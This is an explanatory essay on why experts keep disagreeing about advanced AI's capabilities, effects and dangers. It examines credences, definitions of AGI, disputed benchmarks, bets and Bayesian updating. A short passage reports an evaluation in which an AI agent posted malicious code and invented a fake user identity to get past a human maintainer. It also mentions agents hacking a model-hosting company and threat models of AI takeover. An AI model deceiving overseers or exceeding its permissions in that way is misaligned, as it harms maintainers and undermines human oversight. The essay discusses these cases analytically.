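# Expert disagreement about advanced AI after the capabilities arrive

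## The question, and the argument that evidence will settle it

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will change and how dangerous they will be. By late 2026, many of the abilities that people used to argue about existed, and the experts still disagreed. Because much of the dispute is about the future, it is natural to expect that events will settle it. Two engineers may argue for years over whether a machine will ever manage some task, but once it does, they seem to have nothing left to argue about.

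By then, AI systems could finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) mentions two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI systems settled one earlier in 2026 with a computer-checked proof. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved the other, the Riemann hypothesis, in November with the company's model Claude. Williams also cites measurements of the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that leading systems can complete at least half the time. That length has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

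On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the first of that year's Hinton Lectures, public talks by AI safety researchers held in Toronto on three consecutive evenings and hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless*, by the journalist Paul Wells (2026), quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a lone citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. Hinton told the same audience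 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

Yann LeCun does not expect this. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the research behind today's AI. A few weeks before the lectures, he said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

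Unlike LeCun, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was responding to Christiano. He did so in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published on 27 November. Erdil said he and Christiano differed over one idea, the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the stock of computing hardware stays fixed, and the stock of real-world data roughly so, but better AI systems use them more efficiently to do AI research, which yields still better systems. The loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, compressing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too thin to expect this soon.

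### Three questions that run together

Some of these people are arguing about what AI can do, some about what it will change, and some about how dangerous it is. These questions are worth separating because evidence that settles one may barely help settle another.

A capability is something an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A predicted capability arrives when a system gains it, which may happen on a particular date or over a long period. Tests and demonstrations can often show whether a system has a capability, such as proving a theorem or finishing a day's programming without help.

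The capability's effects also depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one influential position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. In October 2026, Narayanan argued on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies that society already has a road map for it. Someone can hold this view and accept every mathematical result of 2026.

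How dangerous a system is also doesn't follow from how capable it is, since a very capable system might be safe and a mediocre one might do great harm in the wrong place. Hinton made this distinction in Toronto when he said, according to Field's report, that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are "two very different things".

Even careful people confuse one question with another. Patel introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him. He thinks humans will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless the AI companies slow down substantially, but he does not think everyone will probably be dead.

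### Credences, updates and experts

Experts often express these opinions as credences. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person assigns to a claim. Christiano gave several in November, first in Toronto and then in an interview on the same podcast, published a week after the first lecture (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His credences look easy to compare with Erdil's and Kokotajlo's.

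| Forecaster | Claim | Period | Condition | Credence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | three years | development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| Christiano | AI takeover | one year | none | nearer 10% than 1% | Patel, 16 November |
| Christiano | superintelligence | one year | no slowdown | about one in three | Patel, 16 November |
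| Erdil | software-only singularity | three years | none | 10–20% | Patel, 27 November |
| Kokotajlo | software-only singularity | three years | none | over 50% | Patel, 27 November |

Only Erdil and Kokotajlo answer the same question. Christiano's coin flip is the chance of a takeover if nobody slows down. He put the actual risk lower because he hoped governments would slow things down. A takeover is also a different event from a runaway speed-up in AI research, since either could happen without the other. The gap between the coin flip and Erdil's 10–20% therefore doesn't measure how much they disagree. LeCun gave Forlini no number, though "at all" suggests a very low one.

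Christiano described an update of his own, meaning a change of credence in response to evidence. In the interview he said that the danger had gone from a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to a severe one over the next six to twelve months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he updated in response to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to a finding about Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. According to Williams's summary, METR judged that month that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

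An expert here is someone whose work or study has given them detailed knowledge of AI systems or of something those systems affect, such as the labour market or computer security. A person who can train a large model may know little about how factories adopt machinery, and neither kind of knowledge guarantees good forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, but that record does not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI either. Williams notes that a group of superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. An AI system reached that score in July 2025.

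Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain a dispute that divides the three Turing Award winners, two of whom are alarmed and one dismissive. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that experts split like this when a field is immature. By contrast, it claims, nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war threatened a global catastrophe, though this is a guess, since nobody polled them. In most fields immaturity is reassuring, because people cannot build something dangerous, such as a bomb, without understanding it. On the supplement's view, however, AI developers grow their systems without understanding how they work inside, so the systems can become powerful while the theory stays primitive. The supplement is partisan, written to defend the claim that AI may kill everyone,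 but if the split does come from a lack of theory, waiting for more powerful systems to provide evidence will not by itself settle the dispute.

### The convergence argument

The expectation that experts will stop disagreeing once the capabilities arrive can be stated as an argument. It starts with a claim about AI that they dispute and a capability they are waiting for.

1. Experts will agree that the capability has arrived.
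2. They will agree on what its arrival shows.
3. What it shows bears on what they dispute.
4. They will revise their views as far as the evidence warrants.

Therefore the arrival of the capability will end their disagreement. We can call this the convergence argument. Strictly read, its conclusion is slightly stronger than its premises. If the evidence bears only slightly on a claim, people who respond to it perfectly will move a little closer but still disagree. Their disagreement will end only if the evidence bears heavily on the claim.

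The argument looks very good for some disputes. Imagine two mathematicians who disagreed in 2024 about whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis with an AI system's help before 2030. The proof now exists, and others have verified it independently. It leaves little room for interpretation and settles exactly what they disputed, so the one who said no only has to admit being wrong.

If the two mathematicians were instead disputing whether AI will escape human control, they would still agree that the proof is sound. But a theorem about prime numbers is not direct evidence of what an AI system will try to do when it can act in the world. Christiano does treat the mathematical results as evidence about danger, though indirectly. He thinks the results suggest that progress is fast and that fast progress makes superintelligence within a year a real possibility, and he doubts that anyone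 could control it. Erdil objects to the middle step, which relies on a runaway speed-up. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control could accept every step except the last. So people can also disagree about whether evidence bears on a dispute.

Experts find it no easier to agree on what an event shows when the event looks like a direct test of safety. Christiano told his Toronto audience about an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In Field's account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to vouch for the code. Christiano presented this as an example of systems learning to game the process that grades them. Forlini had asked LeCun about comparable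 episodes, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun, like Christiano, accepts that such things happen, but he had "zero concerns". He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, inside badly designed enclosures, and that better engineering would have prevented it all.

Each camp already suspects the other of not revising its views as far as it should. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety usually "have an agenda to push", and called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, deluded. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* gives the other side's complaint, that the dismissive scientists wave concerns away without offering much counterargument. Such accusations are easy to make and don't prove who is failing to listen, but they make it harder for either side to see the other's refusal to budge as an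 honest reading of the evidence.

The argument needs all four premises. If any one of them fails, disagreement can survive the arrival of the capability, though it may still end because one view becomes fashionable or the holdouts retire. The premises also have to be checked separately for each dispute, because a failure in one is no evidence of a failure in another. They may all hold for the question of whether AI can write reliable software, while one fails for the question of how that will affect wages and another for the question of whether the AI is safe.

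### Disagreement that moves, and uncertainty that everyone shares

A disagreement persists if the same people still hold clearly different credences in the same claim after the capability has arrived. It moves if they settle that claim and disagree about another. The two look similar from the outside because the same people are still arguing, but when a disagreement has moved, evidence has helped settle the first claim.

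According to Williams, what he calls responsible scepticism no longer includes the claims that AI systems are fancy autocomplete or that the technology is about to hit a wall. The position is now that the capabilities are real, but that AI may improve itself more slowly, superintelligence may be patchier, and the economy may take longer to change than the alarmed camp expects. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments do not refute the predicted direction of change. But he is describing positions, and a position can change because its holders changed their minds or because different people now hold it. Only a record of what particular people said before and after can show which happened.

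A move can also be an evasion, in which someone who has lost one argument claims that a different one was more important all along. One test is whether they held the new position before the evidence came in. Narayanan and Kapoor did. Their essay appeared well over a year before the mathematical results of late 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also warned that readers who had drifted towards the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a strong model can hardly be much of a reason to drop the thesis. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question, and the power of the next model is not a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor. The software-only singularity does look like a crux for Erdil and Christiano, and one that events could settle.

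Disagreement also differs from uncertainty. Two people who both put the chance of a software-only singularity at 35% are unsure, but they agree. Erdil and Kokotajlo are unsure and also disagree, though less than Patel had expected. By Patel's account, they agreed that their estimates, 20% and something over 50%, are not hugely far apart, and that at either figure the world needs a plan it does not have. The distinction also matters for panels that forecast the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. If a panel's answers range over decades, its members may each be confident of a different year, or they may all consider the same wide range of years plausible.

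## Agreeing that a capability has arrived

The convergence argument assumes experts will agree that a capability has arrived. They had a chance to agree about AGI on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", but he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in the same briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

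Three people judged the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and reached different conclusions about AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, according to Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on "Proto-AGI".

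### One model, several verdicts

Experts disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 definition is economic. Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels in 2023 and built on it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows from human intelligence testing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI by occupations. The simplest definition is by tasks, and it is the starting point of *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a much-discussed comment in *Nature*.

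| Definition by | Source | What a system must do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chen and colleagues | almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do | passes |
| Abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | match a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | fails |
| Occupations | Forecasting Research Institute | beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | fails |
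| Economic value | OpenAI | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with a high degree of autonomy | not shown |
| Level | Google DeepMind | reach one of five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" | at least "Emerging" |

If Chen and colleagues are right, Astra passes the task definition easily, because they thought the weaker models of February 2026 already met it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a stricter test, which gives each of ten abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and mathematics, a tenth of the total score. Only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, and a system with that gap cannot score above 90%. Astra seems to have the same gap. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that the model invents its own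 notation to cope with unfamiliar environments, but then discards it and cannot build on it in the next task.

The occupational definition is even harder to meet. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if its user accepts a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes if the user wants 80%. Few employers would accept that level of reliability from a professional. Another test, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how many they complete as well as a professional would. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test was released. Progress has been fast, but AI systems are still far from being able to do the work of every occupation.

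Bauschard thought the public evidence did not show that Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work. In his view, OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era with a model that had not yet met OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

Google DeepMind's levels grade AI by degree rather than with a single yes or no. "Emerging" means roughly as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), "Competent" matches what most people have meant by AGI. People who accept the scale can still disagree about which level counts as AGI.

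### The case that AGI is already here

Chen and his three co-authors, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, offer no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. They begin with clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, though good at arithmetic, does not. They then reject requirements that no individual human meets, such as knowing everything or excelling in every field. They also don't require an AGI to work like a brain or be smarter than people.

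That leaves breadth across domains such as language, science and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. We credit other people with this because of what they say and do, without examining their brains, and the authors think we should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they consider. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The middle tier is expert performance, including olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. The authors think leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that we don't require the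 third of people.

Much of the comment answers objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, and the discussion below it quote several of the answers. The comment answers the objection that language models never act on their own initiative by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. It answers the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio. It accepts that models state falsehoods with confidence, but argues that people with false memories do the same. It also accepts that models need far more examples than children do, but argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took a single year.

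*Nature* published a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses the comment of redefining AGI. It argues that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on familiar kinds of test do not show. It also argues that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do so with photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. In one comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did, but when the evidence was thin, the humans held back while the models stayed confident.

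The comparison of news ratings is their best evidence, because it identifies something the models do worse, and anyone can repeat the test. Their economic evidence, an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, is weaker because slow adoption could explain such a figure even if the systems were highly capable. They also play down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques. At the time, those results were mostly on isolated problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Millennium Prize results later in the year make that view harder to maintain.

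Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, that only the human mind is a black box. We don't fully understand how brains produce thought, so we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation for people's intelligent behaviour. We do know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without intelligence. But by the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience would seem to explain away human intelligence too. Vannacci holds that we got the concept of intelligence from humans, which gives him a possible answer.

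The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in the discussion at Daily Nous. Another reader asked whether any performance, however good, would persuade him that a system was intelligent if it worked very differently from a human, and Maudlin said that output alone would not. He describes an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible message. In his view, it could handle any task set through a keyboard and would have no intelligence at all. Such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so language models don't work that way. Maudlin replied that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being so big, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

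A third commenter there, Daniel Story, found a tension within the comment itself. It defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. But a definition that uses human tasks as its measure is already biased towards humans, and some of those tasks involve moving about in the world.

Most of these critics accept that the models pass the exams. Marcus and his co-authors dispute how reliable the models are outside exams, a question about capability that better tests can settle. Maudlin and Vannacci question whether performance of any kind is the right evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole argument to functionalism, roughly the theory that something is a mind because of what it does. If that is the source of the disagreement,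 building a better model won't resolve it.

### Whether anyone would know afterwards

Chen and colleagues think that AGI is here and that many people have failed to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI has a definite arrival. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not doubt whether they had succeeded, because a bomb explodes, and its effects on the world were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will not be obvious when AGI has been built, and that no particular level of capability will have sudden effects, so they see no reason to watch for one.

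They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fatal flaw in each. Some, like OpenAI's, rely on a system's impact, which depends on the world as well as the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't and won't. Others rely on what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe this directly, and whenever they have tested for it through behaviour, somebody has built a system that passes without the understanding. The rest rely on performance in tests, but developers can train systems to do well on tests without making them useful.

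In that essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that people might identify AGI in retrospect, once its effects were known. But a few months later they wrote that we won't necessarily know whether AGI has been built "even post facto". They blamed the imprecision of the concept, which is hard to fix, and poor measurement of what AI does now, which is easier to fix.

Their argument is strongest for people who, like them, care about AI's effects. Someone who only wants to know what a system can do can choose a list of abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, and test the system against it. The stronger claim about hindsight seems to go too far. Historians can't name the year in which the Industrial Revolution began, but they still agree that it happened. The same could be true of AGI, especially if it arrives over a long period.

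### Contested, or just vague

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of words whose use competent people dispute endlessly without any of them being confused. He called these essentially contested concepts, and his examples included art and democracy. In his account, to apply such a word to something is to praise it. The thing it names has several parts, which people can weigh differently and reweigh as circumstances change. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. All sides claim to be carrying on the same original achievement, and their rivalry helps to sustain it.

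AGI has some of these features. Aguilera Briones notes that "intelligence" is a word of praise for something with many parts, and that rival parties use the dispute to their own advantage. He predicts from this partial fit that evidence about capabilities will not be enough to end the argument. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related point by calling AGI a "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" and "cruel" do.

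The alternative is that the word is merely vague. "Tall" is vague because nobody can say exactly where it begins, but people agree on what makes one person taller than another and don't worry much about borderline cases. Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence the same way. However, the disputes over AGI are rarely about where to draw the line on a single scale. Hendrycks and colleagues count mental abilities and the Forecasting Research Institute counts jobs, and a system can improve on one measure but not the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI will probably keep combining superhuman abilities with subhuman ones, in which case no single scale could measure it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities, so that AI has reached it in one sense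 but not in another.

The term "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) compared it to "game", a word that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought had no single definition. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, people might argue over whether this was a game, since it is a form of play but involves no choices. They could know everything about rock-staring and still not settle the question, because the word never had to cover such a case before.

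Gallie's idea fits AGI only in part. Everyone uses human intelligence as the model, but it isn't an achievement that rival definitions compete to carry on. Two engineers can also stop saying "AGI", specify a list of tasks and run the tests, whereas people who stopped using the word "democracy" would still have to argue about who should rule. The remaining contest is for a prestigious label that attracts money. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that the shared label gives a false impression that researchers agree on their goals. But it doesn't treat all such contests as harmful, and cites an argument that disagreement about the meaning of privacy has helped that concept adapt to new technology.

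The distinction affects how long the disagreement is likely to last. Ambiguous definitions cause disagreement only while a system satisfies some of them and not others. A system that could do every non-physical job better and more cheaply than the best professionals, and could learn as it went, would probably satisfy every definition in the table. The people who still denied that it was AGI would mostly be those like Maudlin, who care how the system works. So the first premise fails for AGI in 2026 but might come closer to holding later.

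Some people treat the dispute over whether AGI has arrived as evidence about the answer. The online essay *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares the dispute to a trip to New York, where travelers agree on their destination from far away and start to argue about whether they meant Brooklyn or Broadway only as they get close. One commenter put this in terms of probability. If a dispute like the present one is ten times as likely when AGI exists as when it doesn't, someone who started with a credence of 20% should move to about 71%. 虎嗅网 argues the opposite, that the dispute would have stopped if AI had really crossed the line. Neither inference works well when the word is ambiguous. As another commenter objected, if by AGI you mean machines that build enormous structures around stars, other people's disputes about the word give you no reason to expect those structures soon.

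### Precise tests leave room too

An obvious remedy is to drop the word and agree on a test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, requires a player to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. At the launch, the foundation reported that humans could solve every environment and that leading AI models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

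In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both scores can be right, because what a system can do depends on the conditions. Readers have reason to prefer the higher score for judging what the model can achieve with suitable equipment, and the lower one for comparing models on equal terms. 虎嗅网 also reports gaps of up to 37 percentage points on the same problems when only the interface changed.

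A mathematical proof should leave less room for disagreement than a test score. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the first of two Millennium Prize problems solved that year. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. But credit for the proof is disputed, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the proof was published, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

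The theorem is true whoever is right, but where the method came from affects which capability has arrived. If the agents came up with it themselves, the proof shows that AI can find a new way into one of the hardest problems in mathematics. If they started from Buckmaster's idea, it shows that AI can turn a promising idea into a complete proof extraordinarily fast, which is also impressive. Checking the proof by computer can't settle the question, because it only tests whether each step follows.

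People can disagree about the outcome of a bet even when they wrote down the terms in advance. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon master complicated scenes. Generators at the time could draw all the objects in a request but muddled how they fitted together. Alexander published the terms in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022). They listed five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. In June 2025 the best available model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

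The terms of Alexander's bet were a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true, but they didn't prevent a dispute. In September 2022 he announced his victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Readers objected to the robots and to details of the pictures, and he withdrew the claim. He declared victory again in July 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, after a newer model from OpenAI met the terms.

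Nobody had anticipated that a company might forbid its model to draw people, so the terms didn't cover it. Someone also had to look at a picture and judge whether it was "right in every particular". The second claim was much stronger because the models had improved well past the point where such details mattered. People disagreed about whether the capability arrived in 2022 or nearly three years later, and it was easiest to agree once the capability was no longer borderline.

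### Moving the goalposts

Computer scientists have long complained that people stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect, and chess is the standard example. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If people do this with every task, no new capability will make them agree that AI has become intelligent.

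Sometimes, however, critics who drop a test after a machine passes it have learned that the test was worse than they thought. People once took good chess as a sign of general intelligence because humans who played well were usually clever in other ways. Then machines that could do nothing else beat the best players. This showed that chess was a worse sign than people had thought, so it was reasonable to stop using it.

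A critic who changes criteria honestly, rather than to evade a result, first admits that the machine passed the old test. They then explain what the test was supposed to indicate and why they think it failed to do so, giving a reason that would have been just as good before the machine passed. They state the new criterion before the next result comes in, precisely enough that a system could meet it, and apply it equally to people and to every company's models. Aguilera Briones similarly proposes that changes to a definition of AGI should apply only to future results, leave a record and keep earlier results interpretable.

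Marcus and his co-authors do fairly well by this standard when they refuse to count the Turing test, because they point out that the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it in 2014 by exploiting its judges' gullibility, over a decade before GPT-4.5 passed. Their demand for "flexibility, generality, and reliability" does less well, since they don't say how much of each would satisfy them. But Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which does commit its signatories to a number. The ARC tests have changed twice, becoming harder each time. Aguilera Briones considers the first change a model of good practice because the organisers announced it publicly and applied it only to new results, though scores on the two versions can't be compared directly.

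People can also lower the standard for AGI. In 2018 OpenAI said that AGI would outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and in 2026 its president announced the AGI era while calling the term a spiritual concept. Marcus and his co-authors say that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard too. Chen and colleagues can reply that they require of machines only what we require of people.

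### Letting a panel or a judge decide

Forecasters need questions whose answers can eventually be checked, and one solution is to ask whether particular people will agree that a capability has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists under the institute's occupational definition. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes an earlier tournament that asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

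Such rules make it possible to score a forecast, but the forecast is then partly about how people will judge the system. A forecaster might be 90% sure that a system will meet the panel's definition by 2040, but see only a 50% chance that a majority of the panel would then recognise it. If a majority would never vote yes by mistake, she should put the chance of a yes vote by 2040 at 45%. Another forecaster might also say 45% because he trusts the panel to recognise such a system but doubts that it will exist by then. Their forecasts would match even though they disagree about how likely the system is. The answer to the question about Bostrom could also depend on whether he uses the word unusually, changes his mind or declines to comment.

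Whoever judges whether a capability has arrived may also have an interest in the answer. Under a 2019 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's own board could declare that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft would then lose rights to OpenAI's technology, and billions of dollars were at stake. In April 2026, the two companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to *Why there is no AGI*.

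Bettors can agree in advance to abide by a judge's decision, as Alexander and Vitor did, without agreeing to believe it. Similarly, a panel's vote records how many members are convinced at the time. If 51% of them one day say AGI exists, the forecast will come true even though the other 49% remain unconvinced.

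## When new evidence should bring two people closer

Even if the experts agreed that a capability had arrived, the convergence argument would hold only if they also agreed on what its arrival shows. People sometimes disagree about this because they reason badly, but two people who reason perfectly can also look at the same event and end up further apart than they started.

A perfect reasoner, in this sense, has credences that obey the laws of probability and updates them on evidence using Bayes's rule, which follows from those laws.

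### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes's rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone with a credence of 20% in a claim thinks it four times as likely to be false as true, so their odds are 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises a person's credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

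Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that AI will escape human control at 1%, and a worrier puts it at 50%. A new system then does something that both think is twice as likely if AI will escape control as if it won't. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%, and the worrier's go from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. They agree about what the evidence shows, and both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 65.

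| Independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2 | Sceptic | Worrier | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 1 | 2% | 67% | 65 |
| 3 | 7% | 89% | 81 |
| 7 | 56% | 99% | 43 |
| 10 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 |

Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% chance, another gives it 50%, and each new piece of evidence doubles both people's odds. The first piece raises the lower credence by about one percentage point and the higher one by about 17, so the gap between them widens. The gap peaks after the third piece and doesn't fall below its starting size until the seventh. After ten, both people's odds have grown 1,024-fold and they nearly agree.

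Two camps can drift apart after an important result even if neither ignored it. A sceptic who moves from 1% to 2% has responded about as strongly as a worrier who moves from 50% to 67%, because both have roughly doubled their odds. The sceptic will still look stubborn if the changes are compared in percentage points.

### Ten results may amount to one or two

Multiplying the ratios together is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the claim was true, one result wouldn't help you predict the next. Results from AI systems often aren't independent in this way. Once a model has proved a hundred difficult theorems, you would expect it to prove more, whether or not AI is going to escape human control.

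Suppose the first of ten proofs has a likelihood ratio of 2. After producing it, the same model has a 95% chance of producing another if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, so the second proof has a ratio of only about 1.06. If each of the remaining eight also has that ratio, all ten together have a ratio of about 3.3 instead of 1,024. The sceptic ends at 3% and the worrier at 76%, further apart than they began.

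Results from a different company's model, or from a different kind of test, would be closer to independent. But the leading companies use similar methods, so even results from different companies are partly the same evidence. Someone could accept all the mathematical results that alarmed Christiano, count them as one or two observations, and change their view much less than he did.

### Opposite conclusions from the same fact

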